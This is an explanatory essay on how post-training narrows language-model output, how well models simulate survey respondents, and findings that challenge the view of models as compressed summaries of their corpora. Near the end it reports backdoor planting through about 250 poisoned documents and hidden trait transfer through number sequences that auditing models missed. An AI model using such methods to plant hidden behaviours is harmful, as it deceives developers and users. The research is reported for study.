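Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss at each stage for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. They gave every version the same prompts from 15 tasks, sampled 16 responses to each, and calculated how far apart the responses were in meaning, using vectors that represent whole texts. The table shows the share of the base model's variety that remained:

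| Version | After instruction tuning | After preference alignment | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Base model with reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

The reasoning model lost most of this variety in instruction tuning, before any training on rewards or preferences. Its data at that stage was about 2.3 million responses written by just two other AI models. The assistant started from the reasoning model's instruction-tuned weights, was then trained on responses from a wider range of sources, and recovered some of the variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore point to narrow synthetic data as the cause of the loss. Turning off the written reasoning did not bring the variety back, so the format of the responses did not explain the loss.

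The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of source models, because the two versions also differed in other ways. The reinforcement-learning result is also weak evidence about preference rewards for stories, because those runs mostly rewarded mathematics, code and following instructions. The runs kept most of the variety even without a KL penalty. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real training stops well before that.

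*Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared continuations of human stories, including fiction from The New Yorker, and found that every stage of post-training, including reinforcement learning, reduced variation. Karouzos and colleagues, however, found that variety in wording held steady or increased. Vectors also leave out much of what readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found only a moderate correlation (0.42) between vector similarity and people's judgements of similarity in meaning.

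Training on synthetic data could do more damage if repeated. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated rounds of training in which a filter chose which generated samples to keep. When these samples replaced the old data, the smallest group in the data vanished in runs with 100 or 300 samples. The group shrank but survived when the simulation added the samples to the old data instead.

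If developers all trained on one another's outputs, we might also expect their models to converge. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. Newer models repeated themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. But different models grew further apart on 14 of 21, even though their responses became closer in overall meaning. Similarly, in the lighthouse stories, the setting was often the same but the keeper's name depended on the model.

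Skobelev and colleagues add a statistical cause, too little data. Suppose people choose equally between two answers, and small samples lead one model to learn 70% and 30% and another to learn 30% and 70%. The models are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.5. Random errors always push this probability up, but systematic errors can push it down, for example when a model starts with its probability spread too widely. They confirmed this by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages, and found both too much variety and too little. Scarce data is a good explanation for a model fine-tuned on a few hundred examples, but a poor one for Olmo 3's reasoning model, which had millions.

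### When narrowing is wanted

A model that copied the web faithfully would reproduce its errors and abuse. A medical assistant, for example, should not recommend quack cures as often as web pages do. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes alignment as a deliberate attempt to make behaviour more uniform by reinforcing what developers consider safe and desirable. Rios-Sialer objects that the training also narrows things nobody meant to change, and that people who are already thinly represented in the data lose the most.

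Post-training reduces variety partly by removing wrong answers, which is an improvement. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model in Karouzos and colleagues' study got 56% of answers right and the reasoning model 93%. The researchers also measured how much of the loss of variety remained when they counted only correct answers. It was less than 10% in one programming test, 57–64% in mathematics, and 83% in a test of following precise instructions.

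In theory, rewards can remove errors and leave everything else alone. Suppose a base model solves a problem by a common method 40% of the time, solves it by a rare method 10% of the time, and fails the other 50%. If every correct answer earns the same reward and the penalty is weak, the best probabilities are close to 80%, 20% and zero. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the ratio between the two correct methods stays at four to one however weak the penalty is. Such a model would be faithful to the acceptable part of its data. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* treats this filtered distribution as the natural target, but warns that a model unable to represent it exactly may concentrate on the answers most certain to pass.

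Stories have no correct answer to filter by. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from a base model and two post-trained versions of it, with another AI model as the judge, and each post-trained version beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons. But 16 stories from the base model were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, while 16 from either post-trained version were only as varied as about 2.6. Someone who asks for one story is probably better off with a post-trained version, and the sameness becomes obvious only across many requests.

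GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good responses that the base model rarely gives, until the objective favours all good responses equally. In their experiments, this improved both quality and variety. The change would shift the two solution methods from a four-to-one ratio to equal shares, so the model's outputs could be more varied than its corpus and still not match its proportions.

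## Whether a model represents people's opinions

A survey question has no single correct answer, so a pollster who questions a model instead of the public needs its answers to occur in the same proportions as the public's. If 54% of people want education spending to be a top priority, about 54% of the model's answers should agree, and the proportions should also match within each group of voters. These audits usually compare a model's answers with a survey of people rather than with its training data, so they can show that the model represents the public poorly but not why.

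In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues popularized simulated survey respondents. They prompted a model with descriptions of different people and used its answers as a "silicon sample" of the public. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with Pew Research Center survey results and found that base models came closer to the public's answers than post-trained models.

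### Reading opinions from a model

An auditor with access to token probabilities can list the possible answers as A to D and look up the probability of each letter as the next token. This takes only one query, but changing the order or labels of the options can change the result.

Without token probabilities, the auditor can ask the question many times and count the answers, but this can take a lot of queries. An experiment in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) used 1,680 combinations of question and demographic group and repeated each 20 times, for a total of 33,600 queries. The researchers also tried a method that needs fewer queries, in which they asked the model once to state what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

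With any of these methods, researchers can ask the model about the public in general or assign it a persona, such as a Republican or a retired teacher.

### Measuring the distance

The auditor then needs a measure of how far the model's answers are from people's. For answers with a natural order, a common choice is the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. It measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. For a question with k options:

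distance = (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|) / (k − 1)

P₁ is the share of people who chose the first option, P₂ is the share who chose either of the first two, and so on. The Qs are the same running totals for the model. The result is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if all the people are at one end of the scale and all the model's answers are at the other.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives an example from a Pew survey that asked what priority the government should give to increasing spending on education. The first row of the table shows people's answers in rounded percentages, and the other rows are invented. The last column gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares and ignores the order of the options.

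| | Top priority | Important | Lower priority | Should not be done | Earth mover's distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 34 | 8 | 4 | – | – |
| Model A | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Model B | 30 | 34 | 8 | 28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Same answer every time | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Even split | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

For model A, the running totals are 30, 90 and 100, compared with 54, 88 and 96 for people. The differences are 24, 2 and 4 points, which add up to 30. Dividing by 3 gives an earth mover's distance of 10 points, or 0.10. Model B's distance is much larger because it moves 24% of the answers from one end of the scale to the other, although its total variation is slightly smaller. A model that gives the same answer every time still gets 0.21, so a model can have a fairly low distance even if its answers never vary.

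### Giving answers and stating percentages

How researchers measure a model's opinions can change the result. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict how people in 66 countries and regions would answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. They compared the percentages the models stated for each answer with the models' token probabilities for the same answers. For 37% of the questions, the two methods ranked different answers first. The stated percentages were closer to people's answers overall, mainly because the token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options. But the two methods were about equally good at picking the most popular answer.

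A model that states nearly even percentages can look better informed than it is. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-best match, out of 66 countries and regions, for the percentages stated by a post-trained OLMo model, although OLMo's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers split almost evenly between the options, so any model that states nearly even percentages will match them well. Liu and colleagues don't rule out that the model's opinions are close to Mongolians', but the score can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

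Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, argue that earlier studies disagreed because they tested different abilities: emulation, in which a model answers as one respondent at a time and the auditor adds up the answers, and estimation, in which it gives the percentages directly. The researchers tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 questions about economic issues, for the public as a whole and for six groups. For emulation, they used mock interviews and had another model match each free-text reply to one of the survey's four options.

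The table shows earth mover's distances for the largest pair, where lower is better. The distances are measured in steps along the answer scale and are not divided by k − 1, so they can exceed 1.

| | Emulation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, base model | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.643 | 0.347 |
| Even split | 0.582 | 0.582 |

The post-trained model was better at describing public opinion but worse at producing it, as one would expect if post-training narrows a model's outputs. A post-trained model is probably the better choice for a pollster who only wants percentages, while a base model is better for someone who needs varied simulated interviews. But even the base models were far from accurate. Measured by total variation instead, their emulated answers beat an even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

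### Differences within groups and between them

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang and Morgenstern (2024) argue that models tend to make members of a group seem more alike than they are. They support this with studies of four models and 3,200 human participants, covering 16 demographic identities.

A model can understate the disagreement within groups while exaggerating the differences between them. If it assigns every Democrat one answer and every Republican the opposite, each party looks unanimous and the gap between them is as wide as possible. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' interviews, the post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

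da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, introduced three measures to tell such errors apart. Each runs from 0 to 1:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the earth mover's distance between a group's answers in the model and in the survey, averaged over all groups.
- Adaptability shows whether the groups differ by the right amount. The researchers divide the typical distance between two groups in the model by the typical distance in the survey. If the result is above 1, they invert it, so doubling the differences and halving them both score 0.5.
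- Structure shows whether the right groups differ. It is the rank correlation between the model's distances and the survey's, over every pair of groups, with negative values counted as zero.

The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together, so a model that scores zero on one measure scores zero overall.

The researchers used four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The median accuracy across 164 combinations of model, question and method was 0.83, but assigning the survey's overall average to every group was at least as accurate in 157 of them. The median score for structure was only 0.06, so the models mostly failed to reproduce which groups were alike. Chance differences between small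 groups would lower this score even for a second survey of real people, so the models should be compared with the score such a survey would get, not with a perfect score of 1.

Most of the models in this study made groups too similar, but Grief-Albert and colleagues' post-trained models made them too different. The choice of groups may explain the conflict. Four of the six groups in the interviews had political labels, such as "very conservative", which probably lead models to stereotype more than a combination of age, job and marital status does.

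Da Silva and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on Mexican survey answers. This moved the models' average answers closer to Mexico's but did not improve their overall score for groups within the country.

### Answers that belong together

A model can match the public's percentages on every question and still combine the answers in ways that real people rarely do. Suppose half the public supports a tax rise, half supports a tax cut, and almost nobody supports both. A model that answers each question by a separate coin toss will match both percentages, but about a quarter of its simulated people will support both.

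In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (January 2026), Williams, Weeber and colleagues tested this kind of pattern with 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. For both the survey and the model, they calculated each group's average answer to each question, then the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups. Finally, they correlated the model's set of correlations with the survey's.

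One study compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT as ways to make a small model, Phi-3 Mini, represent a group. OpinionGPT is a version of Phi-3 Mini with a separate adapter for each group, trained on Reddit posts. It was closer to the survey on individual questions for most groups, but it reproduced the pattern of correlations less well, scoring 0.09 compared with 0.158 for persona prompts. Two random halves of the real survey agreed at 0.999, so both methods clearly failed to reproduce the pattern. However, the test used only one small model, and correlations between group averages don't show which opinions individuals combine.

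In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared models with 263 individual Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. They gave 47 text-generating models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and position, and had each model answer the whole questionnaire for each person. They also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each answer without writing text.

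The best text-generating model on this measure reproduced the survey's pattern of correlations between questions with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.92 for the real answers of the same 100 employees. That model did far better than Phi-3 Mini, perhaps because the text-generating models answered all the questions in one text and could keep their answers consistent. Of the 47 text-generating models, 33 did better than any decision model.

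The researchers also combined five measures, including answer frequencies and differences between demographic groups, into one score. The best model scored 0.813. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that copies answer frequencies and correlations from data, scored 0.824 when fitted to data from the other 163 employees. Newer models were not consistently better, and in five of ten product lines the latest release scored clearly below an earlier one.

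When the researchers scored everything against only the 100 employees, the best model got 0.84, while a second sample of 100 real employees averaged 0.79. A test that ranks a model above real people is too noisy to show that the best models were as good as people, or nearly so.

The answer frequencies of other employees predicted a person's answers better than any of the decision models did. But the profiles contained little information that helped predict answers, since even a regression fitted to real answers using the same details improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) similarly reports that "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views.

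Predicting individuals accurately can also conflict with matching the population's proportions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* and found that better predictions of individuals did not reliably make the predicted proportions more accurate. Suppose 60% of people with some profile choose A and 40% choose B. A model that always answers A will be right about 60% of them, but will predict that everyone chose A. A model that answers A at random 60% of the time will get the proportions right, but will predict only 52% of individuals correctly.

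### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence for simulated respondents comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show people different messages and measure the difference between their average answers (the treatment effect). In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 such experiments in the United States. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as forecasts by people. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

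This impressive result doesn't contradict the failures above. If a message raises real support from 40% to 50% and simulated support from 60% to 70%, the model is wrong about both groups but right about the effect. A model can also produce realistic responses overall but misestimate the effect, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) indicates. The study behind this result found low correlations for field experiments and for differences in effect between demographic groups. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that the study has since appeared in *Nature*. The published version also reports that the predictions systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

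Survey data can also improve a model directly. Jo fine-tuned a post-trained model with only 1 billion weights on Pew questions, which reduced its average earth mover's distance on held-out questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Changing the temperature alone reduced the distance to 0.17, so much of the original error came from answers that were too concentrated.

### Why a mismatch with people does not show a mismatch with the data

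A model's outputs may differ from survey results and still accurately reflect its training data. Members of a group may write little that developers collect, or filters may remove what they write, as happens with some text in African American English. People who write about a subject may have stronger views than those who only answer a survey about it, and outsiders may have written much of the text about a group. The survey and the training data may also come from different years. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a survey from 2019, but their models' training data ran to 2024 or 2025.

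OpinionGPT's answers matched the survey less well for old people and for people in the Middle East. The mismatch may come from the posts it was trained on, since Reddit's users are mostly young and write in English, or the adapters may have distorted the opinions in those posts. Williams and colleagues compared the answers with the survey but not with the opinions in the posts, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

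To separate these causes, a study would need four figures for the same group, question and period:

1. The share of the group that holds an opinion, from a survey.
2. The share of the group's own writing on the subject that expresses it, before the developer filters the data.
3. The same share in the text that the model trained on.
4. The share of the base model's outputs that express it, with prompts that resemble that text.

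If these were 60%, 50%, 45% and 38%, then 10 points of the 22-point gap between the first and last would come from who writes and what they write about, 5 from filtering and 7 from the model. Confirming that filtering caused the 5 points would require training another model with the removed text put back. The second and third figures are the hardest to get, because few web pages state the author's religion, income or party.

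Two studies have done part of this. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compared models with both people and corpora in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, using 32 questions about US Supreme Court cases. They found relevant documents by keyword and had a language model rate how strongly each one supported the court's decision. The answers from two post-trained OLMo models correlated with the ratings for their own corpus (0.63 and 0.57), but not significantly with the public's answers. On these questions, comparing the models with the survey alone would not have shown how closely they followed their training data.

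In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured support for eight policies, such as a larger welfare state, in training documents and in models' answers. The average correlation between the two was 0.88. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in Olmo 3's pretraining data and by 6.28 to 1 in its instruction-tuning data. So if a model's answers are to the left of the public's, its training data is an obvious place to look for the cause.

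As with word vectors, these correlations don't show whether a model matches the proportions in its corpus or exaggerates them. They are also weak evidence that a model's opinions came from its own corpus, because the four pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model would probably match a corpus it had never trained on almost as well. Neither study measured which groups wrote the documents, so neither can show whether a group's opinions are missing because its members wrote little, because filters removed their text, or because the model failed to learn it.

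## Where the picture of a compressed summary fails

If a model is a compressed summary of its corpus, people should be able to find the basis for its outputs in the corpus and retrieve the facts stored in the model. Each document should affect the model roughly in proportion to its share of the text. Someone who reads the corpus should also be able to tell what a model will learn from it.

Any lossy summary leaves out some detail, so missing detail is not evidence against the picture of a compressed summary. The lighthouse stories are not clear evidence against it either, because post-training may explain them. Other findings are harder to fit into the picture.

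### Facts pieced together from hints

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that gave evidence for a fact without stating it. In one of five tasks, each example gave the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a code number. After training, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning first.

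A person with a map could do the same, because only one large city is about 340 km from London, 880 km from Berlin and 1,050 km from Madrid. But the model was not given a map, and the distances appeared in separate training examples. In another task, models trained on the results of individual coin tosses could determine whether the coin was biased. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even where putting the examples in the prompt did not. The ability was unreliable, though, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

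*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes this as induction, which means inferring a common pattern from separate observations. It cites a related finding that fine-tuned models could describe the behaviour they had learned from their training examples.

A model can output a fact that appears in no document. This is a problem for the comparison with a blurry photocopy, but not for the idea of compression. Storing 1,000 distances to the nearest kilometre takes about 14,000 bits. If the model already stores roughly where cities are, picking one city out of 1,000 takes 10 bits, and the distances follow from that. Chiang's essay made a similar point about arithmetic. A program that derives the rules can compress a file of sums far better than one that looks for repeated text.

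### An algorithm that the literature assumed did not exist

Treutlein and colleagues already knew the answers to their puzzles, but in 2026 AI models solved open mathematical problems, including one about 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false. Each condition has three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", at least one of which must hold. The question is whether some combination of values satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 30 variables give about a billion.

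Faster methods than trying every combination have existed for decades, but they all reduced the exponent only by a fixed proportion. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that nobody could do better. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

The hypothesis is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Here, o(n) means that the exponent becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. The model produced 14 million tokens, or about 27,000 pages, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. An OpenAI model independently found a similar result. Both companies also produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer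 check every step.

Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, the number of steps is at most

2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

where K is a constant. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) outlines how a bound of this form arises. The method builds up a network in levels. Each level squares the number of nodes and reduces the exponent for each bit on the network's connections by a constant factor. A network that starts with 2 nodes has 2^(2^L) after L levels, so the logarithm of its size is 2^L. If the constant factor is √2, the exponent has by then fallen by a factor of (√2)^L, which is the square root of that logarithm.

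The improvement comes very slowly. With K set to 1 for illustration, and logarithms to base 2, the exponent shrinks like this:

| Number of variables | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2^64 | 75% |
| 2^256 | 50% |
| 2^1,024 | 31% |
| 2^4,096 | 19% |

The share eventually approaches zero, which is enough for the refutation. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. For comparison, 2^256 has 78 digits. *Lowered crossover points* estimates that no algorithm of this general type would offer a gain below about 2^6,000 variables. The result therefore has no practical use for solving 3-SAT problems, but it is still new.

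The result is also hard to explain by how common a view is in the training data. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds if not thousands of published results assumed the hypothesis. A model that followed the most common assumption in the literature would have assumed it too. Outsiders can't search either company's training data for the algorithm, but if a known paper had contained one, specialists would have stopped relying on the hypothesis.

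The algorithm does have roots in earlier work. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, and other researchers soon found simpler arguments, with Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posting theirs within days. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof by late November. They credit its main ideas to themselves and say they used ChatGPT extensively to explore them. The ingredients may well have been in the literature already, as with most mathematics, but we don't usually call a new proof a summary of its references.

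A mathematical proof can be checked without the training corpus, so a model can try thousands of arguments and keep one that works, however unusual. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers applies the same selection during training. In both cases, the checking adds information that the corpus did not contain. The picture of a compressed summary leaves this out because it describes pretraining.

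The successes are uneven. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, but Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. The 3-SAT algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Brunner and colleagues think a weaker hypothesis is still plausible. It rules out exponents such as n^0.99, which would be far smaller than the new exponent for large enough n.

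In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow still predicts that AI alone won't find the techniques needed to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He acknowledges that his own record is a reason for caution. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and within five years it was finding proofs itself.

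### Facts that work in only one direction

A summary of the facts in a corpus should let a reader look up a relationship from either end. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that language models can often recall a relationship in only one direction. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

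The web mentions Tom Cruise far more often than his mother, so the researchers also fine-tuned models on invented facts. After training on sentences that gave a name first and a description second, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random name when given the description. They could produce the right name when the fact was in the prompt.

One possible explanation is the training method. When a model trains on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the loss rewards it for predicting her name after his, but not for predicting his name after hers. Consistent with this, Grosse and colleagues found that a document's estimated influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases were in the opposite order from those in the output.

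The models in the 2023 study are long out of date, but the problem has also appeared in a newer one. In 2025 the developers of the diffusion model LLaDA tested it and GPT-4o on pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o supplied the second line from the first 83% of the time, but the first from the second only 34% of the time. LLaDA does not learn strictly from left to right, and its accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

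Neither model is current, and in a newer one, searching the web or listing possible celebrities and recalling each one's mother can mask the weakness. To test whether the newer model can recall a fact in both directions from its weights alone, an auditor would have to turn off search and written reasoning and use facts that the training data states in only one order.

The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A", is strong evidence against treating a model as a summary of knowledge. It is much weaker evidence against treating it as a summary of text, because sentences that begin with Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, are rare. An auditor who fails to get a fact from a model may therefore just have asked for it in the reverse of the order used in the training text, for example by asking who Pfeiffer's son is instead of who Cruise's mother is.

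### A few hundred documents in a very large corpus

A document's influence on a model does not always shrink with its share of the corpus. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in training data that linked a rare phrase to an unwanted behaviour. They trained models of several sizes, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. About 250 documents were enough to implant the behaviour at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

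Two differences may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Hubble experiments, in which a larger corpus diluted the memory of planted passages. The Hubble comparisons kept the model's size fixed, while the models in the poisoning study grew along with the corpus. A simple behaviour is also easier to learn than the exact wording of many passages.

The result contradicts the idea that influence depends on a document's share of the whole corpus, but it is consistent with Shalizi's account, in which a prompt selects the text that tends to follow similar prompts. If a phrase appears only in the planted documents, they make up all of the relevant text, however large the corpus is. A model that matched its corpus perfectly would show the unwanted behaviour whenever a prompt contained the phrase. An audit that compares only overall proportions would miss this behaviour.

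Documents can also differ in influence when they are equally common. *Out-of-Context Abduction* describes experiments in which later training examples confirmed the statements of some sources and contradicted those of others. The models absorbed more from the reliable sources. Counting how often the corpus states something would not reveal this difference.

### A preference hidden in numbers

The hardest finding to reconcile with a compressed summary is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed outputs that broke the required number format, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

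The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and the student had started from the same weights. When they came from different model families, the student usually did not acquire the preference. Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified version of the result, in which the teacher has trained a little from the shared starting point and the student takes one small step towards imitating it.

An invented model with two weights shows how the proof works. Raising the first weight by 1 raises the model's liking for owls by 3 and its typical number by 1. Raising the second weight by 1 raises the liking by 1 and the number by 2. Training moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output being trained:

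| | First weight | Second weight | Liking for owls | Typical number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained to like owls | +0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Student, trained to match the teacher's numbers | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The student has learned half of the teacher's preference without seeing any text about owls. If liking owls had lowered the teacher's numbers instead of raising them, copying the lower numbers would still have increased the student's liking for owls. The student's preference always moves toward the teacher's because, in both models, the same weights produce both the numbers and the liking for owls.

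In a model with a different starting point, the two weights would have different effects. Suppose each unit increase in the first raises the model's preference for owls by 2, and each unit increase in the second lowers it by 1. The same weight changes would then add 0.2 and subtract 0.2, leaving the preference unchanged.

Reading the data does not reveal the preference, because no number in the sequences stands for an owl. The trace consists of slight shifts in how often the teacher produces certain numbers, and these shifts pass the preference only to a model with closely related weights. Cloud and colleagues had other AI models look for the traits in the data, without success. Putting the number sequences in a prompt, instead of training on them, did not pass on the preference either. An auditor may therefore find a provenance record that names the model behind a synthetic dataset more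 useful than the dataset itself.

Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common type of adapter. The paper lists reports of the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, but notes that the GPT results are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

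If the title is right, subliminal learning may be rare when developers train all of a model's weights, but adapters alone could not explain it. Cloud and colleagues also took a small image classifier that had the same starting weights as its teacher, and trained all its weights to imitate the teacher's outputs on random noise. The classifier learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits, even though the outputs it imitated had nothing to do with digits.

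### Summarising and reorganising

Defenders of the summary picture say that models do more than shrink their data. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large models "reorganize and reconstruct" information, as markets and states do. A market price, for instance, reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know, although none of them wrote it down. In their May 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi describe language models as "no more than coarse-grainings" of their corpora, or simplified representations that keep the main features. They add that the models are no less than that, and that people can use them to produce new outputs.

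This answers the Paris experiment well, where the model inferred a location from scattered distances. It also answers part of the 3-SAT result. The 2025 article even suggested that large models might reveal connections across human knowledge that no individual had seen.

The claim that a model's output is "no more than" a compressed summary of its training data is hard to defend when a model writes the equivalent of 27,000 pages and arrives at a proof that contradicts a widely used assumption. Shalizi wrote in April 2025 that these models "aren't reasoning systems" and that they offer access to accumulated intellect, not creative intelligence. He also said he had no idea what feats beyond the reach of individual minds they might accomplish, adding "Maybe we'll find out". The proof is at least something specialists had not managed in 27 years, although they understood it within days.

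The prediction that models are least accurate in rare or new situations is about averages, so one success does not refute it. OpenAI's success rate of under 10% does not clearly support it either, because open problems are hard for people too. A fair test would compare accuracy on problems of similar difficulty that differ in how well the training data covers them.

Reorganisation doesn't explain the reversal curse. Turning "A's mother is B" into "B's child is A" is about the simplest possible rearrangement, so a model that reorganises what it has learned should be good at it. Shalizi's narrower claim, that training fits a model to the distribution of text, explains both the reversal curse and the planted documents much better. Neither claim predicts subliminal learning, because the number sequences contain nothing about owls to summarise or reorganise. The weights that the two models share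 explain this effect.

The broader claim is also difficult to test. If a new algorithm counts as a reorganisation of earlier mathematics, it's hard to think of a correct output that wouldn't. Farrell and Shalizi say they don't try to test their approach against accounts centred on artificial general intelligence, since a complex description is bound to be more accurate than a stylised argument. That is reasonable for an essay about how AI will affect bureaucracies, but an auditor needs a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

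An auditor can test Shalizi's narrower claim by comparing a base model's outputs with its corpus. To test the broader claim, its defenders would first have to specify a kind of problem that no reorganisation of the corpus could solve, and then see whether a model solves it.
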